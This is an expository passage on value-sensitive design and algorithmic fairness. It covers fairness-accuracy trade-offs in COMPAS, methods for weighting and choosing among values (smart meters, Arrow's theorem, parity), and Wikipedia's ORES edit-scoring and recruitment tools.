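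Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that making models fairer reduced their accuracy very little in practice. They studied problems in which an agency must decide who gets limited resources. In an earlier project, they had used a model to help steer people in Los Angeles away from jail and toward social services. The losses in accuracy stayed negligible across several policy areas, amounts of resources and relative group sizes.

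The invented court shows how this could happen. Closing its gap lowered accuracy by four points because everyone was far from the 50% mark, where the court has no reason to prefer one decision to the other. If the 20 people it switched had been at 52% or 48%, each switch would have lost 0.04 correct decisions on average instead of 0.4, and accuracy would have fallen by only 0.4 points. So negligible losses are plausible wherever many people are near the threshold. Rodolfa and colleagues' findings don't show that the same is true for detention in Broward County, where Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated larger losses.

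Biased labels are a more serious problem for COMPAS. Researchers want to know whether someone reoffends, but the data record only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many offenders never appear in the data. If police catch offenders of one race more often than another, the measured error rates may be misleading.

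In the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (2025), Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a myth. His argument centers on the difference between being arrested and reoffending. He cites research showing that police are consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. A model that predicts arrests accurately would then overestimate how often Black defendants reoffend, and releasing more of them could correct the error.

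Suppose 20 of the 50 people in group 1 who seem to have a 70% risk really have a 30% risk, and look more dangerous only because police arrest people in their neighborhood more readily. The two groups are then equally risky. If the court flags all 50, its measured accuracy is 70%, but its true accuracy is 66%. If the court closes the gap between the groups by releasing 20 of the 50, its measured accuracy drops from 70% to 66%.

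The true loss is much smaller, but not zero. The court can't tell which 20 people have the wrong score, so it must choose at random from all 50, whose average true risk is 54%. Releasing 20 of them lowers true accuracy from 66% to 65.2%. If more than half of the 50 had the wrong score, their average risk would be below 50%, and releasing them would make the court more accurate. Cofone accepts that a fairness adjustment may correct too much or too little, depending on the size of the bias.

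If the court closed the gap by flagging 20 more people in group 2, true accuracy would fall to 62%, because those people really are low-risk. Biased labels can therefore justify releasing more people from the group that police arrest too readily, but not detaining more people from the other group.

According to Cofone, fairness necessarily reduces accuracy only if three conditions hold: the recorded outcome closely tracks the true one, the recorded outcome is unbiased, and the definition of fairness does not itself include accuracy. The original version of the court example meets all three, so the trade-off there is real. The first two conditions are a sensible check on labels, but the third is mistaken.

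Equalizing error rates can reduce accuracy, although Cofone argues that the two can't conflict because a measure such as equal error rates is made from accuracy figures. In the original example, the false positive rate is 30% in group 1 and 15.5% in group 2. The most accurate way to equalize the rates is to flag 12 more low-risk people in group 2, which raises its rate to 30% and lowers accuracy from 70% to 67.6%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also found a trade-off when they equalized false positive rates.

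Fazelpour makes a different objection, which applies even when the labels are good. A trade-off between two measures shows a conflict between values only if the measures represent those values well. The model is also one part of a process that includes people and institutions, and its effects can change over time. He argues that giving up some performance on one measure can sometimes advance both values in practice.

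Suppose the court closes the gap by flagging 40 people in each group, but judges make the final decision. If they detain 80% of the flagged people in group 1 and 50% in group 2, they detain 32 people from group 1 and 20 from group 2. The court has given up four points of accuracy in its flags and still has a 12-point gap in detention. Training the judges might have reduced that gap without changing the score. Fazelpour's argument implies that the court should measure detentions as well as flags, though the frontier remains.

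### What value-sensitive design would ask of COMPAS

Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, open with the COMPAS dispute and argue that research on algorithmic fairness has taken up only parts of value-sensitive design. This research often leaves out the approach's attention to indirect stakeholders, who for COMPAS include defendants, their families, victims of crime, and people in heavily policed neighborhoods, whose arrests shape the data. A designer would ask them what they feared from a wrong score before choosing a fairness measure. Some defendants might object more to a secret formula than to the error rates in dispute, because they can't challenge a calculation they can't see.

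Designers would also ask how the score will be used. Broward County used it mainly to decide on detention, where a false positive can put an innocent person in jail. But Chouldechova points out that some risk scores exist to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, so a high score brings help. If COMPAS decided who got drug treatment or job training, the false negative rate would matter most, as it does for food subsidies. That rate was higher for white defendants, so they would have the stronger complaint. The same error rates can therefore support a charge of bias against either group, depending on what a high score leads to.

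Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention social services for released defendants and supervision outside jail as alternatives to detention. In the invented court, flagging 40 people in each group would mean jailing about 28 people who would not have reoffended. If a flag led to regular meetings with an officer instead, the same 28 people would be wrongly flagged, but each mistake would do much less harm. The court would have to accept, though, that some of the other 52 flagged people might reoffend while under supervision.

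Some evidence suggests that scores can support this approach. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a Virginia study that randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt supervision guidelines based on a risk score. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and the people released were on average less risky than those released by other agencies. This doesn't show that COMPAS would work equally well, but it suggests that a county could use a score to detain fewer people.

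Simon and colleagues go further, arguing that algorithms shouldn't make some kinds of decisions. They warn that people tend to trust machines too much and may stop looking for evidence that contradicts them. They also want society to address the injustices that produce biased data, which adjusting a threshold can't do.

But a county that dropped COMPAS would still have to decide whom to release. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical risk scores tend to be more accurate than professional judgment, and she notes that researchers have also investigated racial bias in human decisions. A designer would need to know how often Broward County's judges make each kind of mistake without the score, and about which defendants, before recommending that the county abandon it.

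## Smart meters and the weighting of values by number

A court that has worked out its frontier still has to choose a point on it. One approach is to give each value a numerical weight for how much it matters and pick the option with the highest weighted total. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried this on smart electricity meters, explicitly as an addition to value-sensitive design. They got definite numbers, but it is much less clear how a designer could use them.

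### Ten experts weigh a smart meter

A smart meter records how much electricity a household uses and automatically sends the readings to the energy company. The Netherlands planned to make the meters compulsory but neglected concerns such as privacy. People rejected the plan, and the rollout fell several years behind.

To find out which values matter most for acceptance, van de Kaa, Rezaei and colleagues (2019), in *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design*, drew up lists of values from published research and had three specialists check them. One list covers acceptance by society and policymakers, another acceptance by the market, and another acceptance by households. Ten experts then weighed each list by the best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei, one of the researchers, had devised earlier. For each list, an expert takes these steps:

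1. Pick the most important value (the "best") and the least important (the "worst").
2. Say how much more important the best is than each other value, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).
3. Say, on the same scale, how much more important each other value is than the worst.

A computer then looks for the weights that fit these answers as closely as possible. Write *w* for a weight, *B* for the best value, *W* for the worst, *a*(*B*, *j*) for the expert's answer comparing the best with value *j*, and *a*(*j*, *W*) for the answer comparing *j* with the worst. The computer makes *ξ* as small as it can while keeping

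|*w*(*B*) − *a*(*B*, *j*) × *w*(*j*)| ≤ *ξ* and |*w*(*j*) − *a*(*j*, *W*) × *w*(*W*)| ≤ *ξ*

for every value *j*. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. So *ξ* is the largest mismatch between the weights and the answers, and it is zero if the answers fit together perfectly.

Suppose a lender judges equal error rates twice as important as accuracy and four times as important as being able to explain its decisions, and judges accuracy twice as important as explanation. These judgments are consistent, since 2 × 2 = 4, and weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 fit them exactly. If the lender instead judged accuracy three times as important as explanation, its judgments would be inconsistent, because 2 × 3 is 6, not 4. The closest fit would then be 9/16, 5/16 and 2/16, with a mismatch of 1/16.

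The method's main attraction is that it needs few comparisons. An expert weighing eight values makes 13, while comparing every pair would take 28. Van de Kaa's team also argues that people find it easy to say which of two values matters more but hard to say by how much, and that making every comparison against the best or worst value gives more reliable answers.

The table shows the average weights. It leaves out seven values that appear on only one list, and a dash means that a value wasn't on that list.

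| Value | Society and policymakers | Market | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.176 | – | 0.157 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.150 | – | 0.080 |
| Procedural justice (honest, unbiased information in decisions) | 0.146 | 0.112 | – |
| Reliability | 0.121 | 0.134 | – |
| Cost-effectiveness | 0.113 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Trust | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| Compatibility | 0.093 | 0.124 | – |
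| Autonomy | 0.091 | – | 0.104 |
| Distributive justice (a fair split of costs and benefits) | – | – | 0.048 |

Privacy ranked first for society and households, and cost-effectiveness ranked first for the market. Distributive justice, probably the closest value on the lists to a fairness measure, ranked last for households, with less than a third of privacy's weight.

The researchers did not ask households how much they care about fairness, so the results don't show that households care little about it. Instead, they told the ten experts to put themselves in the public's place. Three of the ten were doctoral students, and four worked or had worked for grid operators. Van de Kaa and colleagues acknowledge that one expert may not be able to speak for a whole group, and they call the study a proof of concept. They also describe it as the first hard evidence that guaranteeing privacy matters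 for acceptance, which seems too strong a claim to base on ten people's guesses about the public.

The experts were also less consistent than the researchers suggest. Their average mismatch was between 0.052 and 0.056, which the researchers count as high consistency, but this is close to the 0.0625 of the lender that contradicted itself. The experts divided the total among eight or nine values rather than the lender's three, so their weights were smaller and an error of that size is proportionally larger.

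### A weight needs a unit

A deeper problem is that the experts compared values without knowing how much of each was at stake. Privacy may matter more than reliability in general, but few people would put up with a daily blackout to keep one meter reading secret. A designer choosing between real meters has to combine the weights with scores for each meter, and the weights don't determine how to do that.

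A theorem about voting helps to explain the difficulty. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered how a group might combine its members' rankings of three or more options into one. He set some modest conditions. The procedure should accept any rankings and always produce a complete and consistent order. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's order of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available, and no single member should dictate the result. Arrow proved that no procedure can satisfy all these conditions.

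The theorem still holds if values take the place of voters. Suppose three models rank P, Q, R by accuracy; Q, R, P by fairness; and R, P, Q by ease of explanation. P beats Q on two of the three values, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so majority voting produces a cycle. Giving one value more weight doesn't solve the problem in general, because it only gives that value extra votes.

Arrow's result rules out a procedure that works for every possible set of rankings, so a designer may still find a clear answer in a particular case. Designers can also avoid this limit if they know how much better each option is on each value and can compare those amounts across values. A weighted total uses such amounts, but someone first has to put accuracy and fairness on comparable scales.

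A common way to do this is to rescale each measure so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose an agency uses this rule and weights accuracy and fairness equally. Model A has an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap between groups of 0.10. Model B has an accuracy of 0.67 and a gap of 0.02. Each model scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other, so they tie. Now suppose the agency adds a third model that nobody would choose.

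| Models available | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| A, B, and C (accuracy 0.66, gap 0.20) | 0.78 | 0.63 | A |
| A, B, and D (accuracy 0.40, gap 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.95 | B |

Model C is worse than both A and B on both measures. Model D is far less accurate than A or B, and its gap is no smaller than either of theirs. Yet adding C makes the agency choose A, and adding D makes it choose B. This breaks Arrow's condition that the choice between two options should not depend on a third, and it would let a developer who preferred A get it by adding a bad model like C to the list.

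The weights stayed equal, but the trade-off they implied between accuracy and the gap changed with the set of models available. With only A and B, three points of accuracy counted as much as eight points of gap. Model C widened the range of gaps to 18 points, so each point of gap counted for less. Model D widened the range of accuracy to 30 points, so each point of accuracy counted for less.

The agency could avoid this by fixing an exchange rate before it sees the models. If it decides that one point of accuracy is worth two points of gap, A's three-point lead in accuracy is worth six points of gap. B's gap is eight points smaller, so B ranks above A regardless of which other models are available. At a rate of three to one, A ranks above B. Calling accuracy and fairness "equally important" does not decide between the models unless someone also specifies the rate.

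### Six ways to choose a screening model

Van de Poel (2024), who co-wrote the smart meter study, describes weighting in *Design for values* as only one of several approaches to a conflict between values. Designers can optimize, set minimum standards, reinterpret a value, or invent a better option. There are three main ways to optimize, which makes six methods in all. They are easier to compare on the lender's four screening models from the loan example, which all lie on a frontier.

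| Model | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Best choice if one point of accuracy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 20 points | more than 9 points of gap |
| 2 | 81% | 11 points | 3.5 to 9 points of gap |
| 3 | 79% | 4 points | 0.8 to 3.5 points of gap |
| 4 | 74% | 0 | less than 0.8 points of gap |

Cost-benefit analysis expresses everything in money. The lender would price each wrong refusal, each bad loan and the gap between groups, then choose the model with the greatest net benefit. But the gap has no market price, and surveys are a poor substitute. People put a lower price on a piece of nature when asked what they would pay for it than when asked what they would accept to give it up.

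**Direct trade-offs** use an exchange rate between the measures instead of converting them to money, as in the last column of the table. The rate needn't be constant. A lender might reasonably give up more accuracy to reduce a gap from 20 points to 16 than from 4 points to 0.

The quality of a trade-off also depends on the measures used in it. Model 4 closes the gap by wrongly refusing more creditworthy people in both groups than Model 3 does, but if the gap is given weight, closing it still counts in Model 4's favour. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* similarly identifies cases where requirements meant to increase fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off.

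Under **maximin**, the lender judges each model by the value it serves worst and picks the model whose weakest point is least bad. If the lender considers the gaps of Models 1 and 2 poor, the accuracy of Model 4 poor, and Model 3 at least acceptable on both, it chooses Model 3. The lender needs no exchange rate between accuracy and fairness, but it must judge whether 74% accuracy is as bad as an 11-point gap. A drawback is that maximin rules out a model that is slightly worse at its weakest point, even if that model is much better at everything else.

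**Satisficing** sets a minimum standard for each value and accepts any option that meets them all. If the lender required at least 78% accuracy and a gap of at most 12 points, Models 2 and 3 would pass, and the lender would need another way to choose between them.

Refrigerator makers used satisficing when they had to replace CFC 12, a coolant that damages the ozone layer. They wanted a coolant that was not flammable, not toxic, and quick to break down in the atmosphere. Adding hydrogen atoms to such a coolant shortens its atmospheric life but makes it more flammable, so safety and sustainability conflicted. Two engineers set a limit on each property, basing the limits on flammability and toxicity on existing technical codes. Among the main candidates, only HFC-134a met all the limits, and the industry preferred it. Environmental groups objected that the environmental limit was too lenient,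 because HFC-134a causes much more global warming than a flammable coolant would.

**Judgment** means reinterpreting a value in light of its purpose. Greenpeace persuaded a manufacturer from the former East Germany to use a flammable coolant. The refrigerator got safety approval from a German certification institute, and other European makers later switched to propane and isobutane. Designers had redefined safety from a coolant that can't burn to a refrigerator that is unlikely to explode. The lender could likewise ask what equal error rates are meant to protect. If the aim is to get loans to creditworthy people in the worse-treated group, a quick second review of refusals might help them more than a smaller gap in the scores. The risk is that the lender will reinterpret fairness so loosely that it no longer has to do anything to meet it.

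**Innovation** means looking for an option that doesn't exist yet. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to dam an estuary called the Eastern Scheldt. Environmentalists and fishermen objected. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close when a flood threatened, which protected both people and wildlife reasonably well. The lender might similarly collect better information about applicants, which can move the whole frontier between fairness and accuracy.

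Several of these methods work better together. Van de Kaa and colleagues suggest first removing the options that violate a value people won't trade, then weighing the rest. This is like setting a maximum gap before surveying the lender's applicants, but with an exchange rate in place of the survey. The lender therefore has to justify both the limit and the rate.

### Options that are on a par

Some philosophers think the search for an exchange rate is misguided because certain values are incommensurable, meaning they cannot be measured on a common scale. *Parity and the resolution of value conflicts in design* applies this idea to value-sensitive design. It argues that one design can be neither better nor worse than another, yet not equal to it. Such designs are "on a par", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

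Suppose a committee can't decide between Models A and B. If the models were equally good, raising A's accuracy from 70% to 70.1% would make A better, just as adding a cent to one of two equal piles of money makes it larger. But the committee would probably still be undecided. So the models weren't equally good, and the committee wasn't wrong to hesitate.

The paper's main example is a choice between two nuclear reactors, one rated 8 for security and 4 for sustainability and the other rated 3 and 9. If a security rating of 3 were unacceptable, that would rule out the second reactor. If it is acceptable, and no other consideration favors either reactor overall, the ordinary reasons don't decide between them, and the group making the choice should commit itself. A society that decides to be green gives itself a new reason to choose the more sustainable reactor, much as promising to meet a friend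 for lunch gives you a reason to turn up. Such a commitment counts only when the ordinary reasons don't decide the matter, so a group can't use it to justify a bad option.

This also supports using surveys, such as those that identify value dams and flows, to choose between acceptable designs. If the designs are on a par, the survey just shows what the group is willing to commit to.

Parity describes hard choices better than a weighted total, which always produces a winner or an exact tie. It is less helpful for deciding which choices are hard. The lender might say that all four of its models are on a par and choose the most accurate. A creditworthy applicant in the group that Model 1 wrongly refuses 30% of the time would say that the reasons against that model are enough to rule it out. The lender and the applicant need a standard for what is unacceptable, which parity doesn't supply.

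They would also disagree about who should make the commitment. The paper suggests as a rule of thumb that the people affected by a choice should make it. For a social media feed, the company, each user or the government might decide, depending on how far the effects reach. But if the lender's customers made the commitment by majority vote, they might well choose Model 1, as they did in the first count of the survey, and outvote the small group it harms.

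Commitments also have to last. Suppose an agency thinks Model B is on a par with both Model A and a slightly inferior version of A that has an accuracy of 0.69 and a gap of 0.11. It could switch from A to B one year and from B to the inferior version the next. Each switch would seem acceptable, but the agency would end up with a model worse on both measures than the one it started with. A binding commitment to B would prevent this, but it would also make a mistaken commitment harder to correct.

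### The argument for adding up

The best defense of weights comes from outside value-sensitive design. Kinney (2025) argues in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* that people who care about several measures of accuracy and fairness should combine them in a weighted sum. The argument adapts a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of different people.

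Kinney starts by giving each measure a utility function, which records how much the decision-maker values each level of that measure. An improvement from a very low level may be worth more than the same improvement from a high one. Kinney then proposes a rule for choosing under uncertainty: if two gambles are equally good on every measure considered separately, they are equally good overall. It follows from Harsanyi's theorem that the overall value must have this form:

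overall value = constant + (weight 1 × utility of measure 1) + (weight 2 × utility of measure 2) + …

For example, a lender is moving into a new city and doesn't know how well its models will work there. Model X has an even chance of doing well on both accuracy and fairness or badly on both. Model Y will do well on one and badly on the other, with an even chance of either. Each model therefore has a 50% chance of doing well on accuracy and a 50% chance of doing well on fairness, so Kinney's rule requires the lender to be indifferent between them. Any weighted sum gives the same result. Under maximin, X is better because Y always does badly on one value. A cautious lender might prefer Y because it never does badly on both.

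Both preferences seem fairly reasonable, so the rule is less obvious than it first appears. Kinney considers a related objection by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, that two gambles can look equally good to everyone in advance even though only one of them could leave somebody very badly off. Kinney accepts that this matters when the utilities represent the well-being of real people. But here each one represents an imaginary person who cares about a single measure and has no other life that could go badly. This reply works better for accuracy measures than for fairness measures, because when a model has a high false positive rate for one group, actual people in that group are denied loans they would have repaid.

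Kinney also allows for people who care about how measures interact, such as someone who thinks fairness matters more when accuracy is low. They can add a utility function that depends on both measures. This makes the theory more realistic but far weaker, since a sum that may include any joint function of accuracy and fairness can represent almost any preference.

The choice of utility functions can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the gap for the lender's Model 2 were 16 points instead of 11. Model 2 would still be on the frontier, but no fixed exchange rate between accuracy and gap would make it the best choice. It would beat Model 1 only if a point of accuracy were worth less than four points of gap, and it would beat Model 3 only if a point were worth more than six. A lender that minded large gaps much more than small ones could still sensibly choose Model 2. If the penalty grew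 with the square of the gap, some weights would make Model 2 the best choice.

Kinney illustrates the formula with COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, using 7,212 cases from Broward County. Kinney converts each score to a probability, so a 7 becomes a predicted 70% chance of reoffending. The best possible value of each of the three measures is zero.

| Measure | COMPAS | Utility, first version | Utility, second version |
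|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, based on the squared error of each prediction | −0.459 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes heavily | −0.740 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Racial gap in the average risk predicted for people who did not reoffend | −0.145 | 6.90 | 1.93 |

Predicting 50% for everyone would give a Brier score of −0.5 and a logarithmic score of −0.693. Interpreted this way, COMPAS is slightly better than that on one of these measures and slightly worse on the other. Among people who did not reoffend, the average predicted risk was nearly 44% for Black defendants and 29% for everyone else.

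In the first version, the utility of each measure is one divided by its distance from zero. COMPAS has its highest overall value when all the weight is on fairness, which is odd for a score that became famous for being unfair. Kinney suggests either accepting that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair, or changing the utility function. In the second version, a logarithm reduces the fairness utility to 1.93, and COMPAS does best when all the weight is on the Brier score.

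Neither version shows whether COMPAS is more accurate than fair, because the utilities have no common unit. Comparing 6.90 with 2.18 is as arbitrary as the agency's rescaled scores. Kinney warns against reading much into a single overall value and says the formula is mainly useful for comparing algorithms with the weights and utilities held fixed, which is a more modest and better use. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, or even require them to be positive, and Kinney leaves them to moral and political debate.

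### Whose weights?

Some recent tools let stakeholders set the weights themselves. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, offer eight fairness measures, each a ratio in which 1 means parity. The measures come from three choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to accept existing differences in risk or try to correct for them, and whether to cover everyone or only people who truly have the outcome. Stakeholders divide the weight among the measures, and a separate number sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. Developers then train a model to match these settings.

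The researchers tried this on data from COMPAS cases with two imagined stakeholders. Public safety advocates wanted people who reoffended and had similar criminal records to get similar scores, whatever their race. Civil rights organizations wanted average scores to be similar across racial groups.

| Weight on the safety advocates' measure | Weight on the civil rights measure | Safety advocates' ratio | Civil rights ratio | Accuracy |
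|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.62% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.66% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.31% |

The table's accuracy figures are suspicious, which casts doubt on how easy it makes a compromise look. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in Broward County, so a simple model that is right more than 92% of the time probably had access to information that reveals the outcome. The model closest to the safety advocates' wishes was also the least accurate, although the paper describes these advocates as wanting to minimize prediction errors. Weights on a single fairness measure may therefore misrepresent a stakeholder's aims.

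The tool also plots how the measures change as the weights do. Choosing a point on such a curve is probably easier than setting weights directly, because people can see the consequences. Similarly, in Friedman and Hendry's experience, questions about specific features worked better than abstract questions about balancing values. But Rahman and colleagues inferred the stakeholders' preferences from published literature and still plan to test the tool with users, so nobody yet knows whether real advocates would understand the curves or agree on a point.

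Weights can also settle only disagreements about how important a value is. Van de Poel points out that stakeholders may disagree as well about whether a value is relevant, what it means, or what it requires of a particular design. The dispute over COMPAS was mostly about what fairness requires of a score. ProPublica and Northpointe could have given fairness the same weight and still recommended different models. Van de Poel also warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of marginalized people and future generations.

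Even when people agree on what each value means, the weights depend on whose view they are supposed to represent. In the smart meter study, environmental sustainability had a weight of 0.150 for society and policymakers but 0.080 for households. The same ten experts produced both weights by imagining different points of view, so the difference is weak evidence about real households. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 users about system prompts, the hidden instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves, and found that they gave particular priority to privacy and freedom from bias. Privacy was important in both studies, but the survey gives little reason to think that fairness belongs at the bottom of a list. The comparison is rough because a chatbot is very different from an electricity meter.

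A designer could ask everyone and average the answers, but the average may depend on the wording. Suppose half the people surveyed think a point of accuracy is worth ten points of gap, and would choose Model 1, while the other half think it is worth half a point, and would choose Model 4. The average is 5.25 points, so the designer would choose Model 2. If the designer instead asks how many points of accuracy a point of gap is worth, the same people answer 0.1 and 2, and the average is 1.05. That makes a point of accuracy worth about 0.95 points of gap, so the designer would choose Model 3.

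## Wikipedia's models for scoring edits

The experts who weighed values for smart meters never saw a designer use their weights, but on Wikipedia, researchers explicitly applied value-sensitive design to software that volunteers used. The researchers built one tool with it from the start and later used it to study another already running.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most changes appear immediately, without review. Volunteers called patrollers then look for bad edits and revert (undo) them. Most bad edits come from new or unregistered editors, but future volunteers also come from this group, and Wikipedia has struggled to keep them.

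### A recruitment tool in five steps

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, adapted the method for people who build algorithms. Their version has five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders and find out what they value.
2. Choose algorithms that fit those values, and build prototypes.
3. Work out how to test the prototypes in a way the community accepts.
4. Deploy them, collect feedback and refine them.
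5. Evaluate acceptance, accuracy and impact separately.

The team tried the steps on WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve articles on one topic, such as military history. In July 2017, 506 of these groups were active, down from a peak of about 2,157. The team wanted a program that would suggest new members.

It posted questions on 23 projects' pages to ask the groups' organizers what they wanted, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. It relied on earlier research for the views of newcomers and of Wikipedia as a whole. Organizers tended to prefer editors with some experience, while Wikipedia also needed to keep beginners. The organizers also wanted to send the invitations themselves, and one didn't want "to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

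The team then adapted the dams and flows technique from the code library. It dropped fully automatic invitations because some people strongly objected, and it built several matching algorithms because people disagreed about what makes a good match. It also ranked beginners (5 to 99 edits) separately from more experienced editors (100 to 999), who would otherwise have taken their places on the list.

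For the third step, the team published its plan on Wikipedia's forums and sent suggestions only to organizers who had signed up. Sixteen organizers used the tool actively over six months. They soon noticed that it had suggested people with warnings or blocks for vandalism, so the team filtered those people out.

The tool made 385 suggestions. Organizers rated 229 of them and sent 100 invitations.

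| How the program matched an editor to a project | Average rating (1 to 5) | Share invited |
|---|---|---|
| Recent edits to the project's articles | 3.24 | 47% |
| Overlap with articles that members had edited | 2.76 | 28% |
| Similar topics | 2.36 | 16% |
| Messages to current members | 2.33 | 22% |

These ratings are mediocre, but the organizers' comments were positive. A person checked every suggestion, so a bad one took a little of an organizer's time and did not affect the candidate. The team was right to assess accuracy and acceptance separately.

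Organizers invited 34% of the experienced candidates and 32% of the beginners, so an audit that compared those rates would have found equal treatment. But the invitations seem to have helped only the experienced candidates. Their edits to the project's articles fell by 19% from one week to the next if an organizer had invited them and by 62% if nobody had contacted them. Beginners' edits fell by a little over 80% whether or not they were invited. One beginner replied to an invitation that they couldn't find the project's page.

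The organizers may have picked people who were going to stay anyway, so this doesn't prove that the invitations worked. Invitations that the lead researcher sent to randomly chosen candidates had no detectable effect.

### ORES and its two kinds of error

One of the tool's designers, Aaron Halfaker, had also created ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service. He worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers. From 2015, ORES scored each edit on how likely it was to be damaging. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, calculate that checking ten edits a minute, it would take 483 hours a day to review all 290,000 daily edits to the various Wikipedias. A model that let patrollers skip 90% of the edits would cut that to 48 hours.

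A false negative leaves vandalism in place for readers to find. A false positive flags a good edit as damaging, and if someone then reverts it, a well-meaning newcomer may give up editing. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, cite research in which newcomers "left in droves" after algorithmic tools rudely reverted their first edits.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the models' errors. Halfaker and Geiger give test results for 19,445 edits to English Wikipedia, of which 743 were damaging. At its default setting, the model flagged 412 of the damaging edits and 713 good ones. It therefore classified 94.6% of the edits correctly, while a model that flagged nothing would have classified 96.2% correctly. Patrollers still found the model much more useful than no model.

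ORES let developers request a threshold that suited their purpose, such as the one that lets patrollers skip the most edits while still catching 75% of the damage. For English Wikipedia, that threshold was 0.32. Its published error rates imply roughly the following for every 1,000 edits.

| | Damaging | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 26 | 84 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 881 | 890 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

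The 84 false positives take patrollers about eight minutes to review, but if a bot reverts everything the model flags, 84 people lose good work. Smith and colleagues describe a bot on Spanish Wikipedia, Patrobot, that reverted any edit ORES scored as more likely to be vandalism than not. At that setting, three-quarters of its reverts were mistakes, and it ran for weeks because the community had no way to turn it off. For such a bot, Halfaker advises first deciding how often its flags must be right, and only then trying to catch as much damage as possible.

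### What the interviews found

Smith and colleagues interviewed 16 people about ORES, including editors, volunteer developers, outside researchers and Wikimedia staff. They found five shared values: ORES should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave final decisions to people, support different ways of working, encourage a diverse range of editors, and help establish which people and algorithms are trustworthy.

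Some of these values conflict. Patrollers want to remove bad edits within seconds, but one developer worried about how this affects people who make honest mistakes. He suggested leaving such mistakes for later, since the worst result might be a syntax error that stays up for a day. Others wanted newcomers to know when an algorithm had reverted them and how to reach a human. An audit of error rates would have missed these concerns, because two Wikipedias with the same false positive rate could treat newcomers whose good edits were wrongly flagged very differently.

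Volunteers had already changed ORES in a similar way. When they discussed what "damaging" meant, patrollers said they wanted to respond differently to vandals and to people who had misunderstood a rule. Halfaker's team therefore built one model for damage and another for good faith, so patrollers could look for honest mistakes and offer help. Italian editors collected false positives and noticed that ORES was treating "ha", a common Italian verb, as laughter. The engineers' fix clearly improved the model, which helped both patrollers and newcomers without a tradeoff.

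Halfaker faced a harder choice over what he called "rap sheets", the warnings an editor has received in the past. Including them would have made ORES more accurate, but he left them out on ethical grounds and scored the edit itself. He told the interviewers that this nearly doubled the number of edits patrollers might have to review, and that it still bothered him. This is an unusually clear case of someone giving up accuracy for fairness while knowing roughly how much extra work it would create. But Halfaker made the choice himself, and patrollers had to do that work. The recruitment tool did use past warnings, at the organizers' request. The difference is defensible, since missing out on an invitation is a much smaller harm than losing an edit.

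ORES still took account of whether an editor had registered. When Halfaker and Geiger scored the same edit twice, the model gave it a 6.1% chance of being damaging if the editor was registered and 8.8% if not. Neither score is close to a typical threshold for flagging, but a borderline edit could be flagged or not depending only on whether its editor had registered.

The editors in Smith and colleagues' study would rather have ORES flag too much than too little, as long as people check the flags. The researchers recommend that stakeholders choose the thresholds, and give sample requests that a community might make. One, meant to protect newcomers, is to minimize false negatives among them while keeping the overall error below 10%. This seems backwards, because by the paper's own definition, false positives are the errors that hurt newcomers.

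Swapping the errors doesn't fix the request, because a model that flags nothing would meet it perfectly and be useless. Only about 4% of edits are damaging, so that model would have an overall error of 4% and never wrongly accuse a newcomer. A workable request also needs to set a minimum share of damaging edits that the model must catch. The interviews give reasons to protect newcomers, but they don't give that minimum or show how much vandalism readers should tolerate in return.

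Smith and colleagues were surprised to find no obvious conflicts between stakeholder groups. The sample may explain this, since the paper identifies only one participant as a newcomer, with about 300 edits, and lists no unregistered editors. The researchers acknowledge that newcomers are especially hard to recruit.

A 2020 statistical study, *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness*, found a problem that the interviews didn't. It compared edits scored just above and just below the "maybe damaging" threshold, which are almost equally likely to be bad. For editors without a user page (a personal profile, which many newcomers lack), a flag raised the chance of a revert from 5.6% to 18.1%. For editors with one, it rose only from 4% to 7.4%. The same flag therefore did more harm to people who looked like outsiders. However, flags had less effect on unregistered editors than on registered ones,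 perhaps because patrollers were already watching unregistered editors closely.

### Letting people see the options

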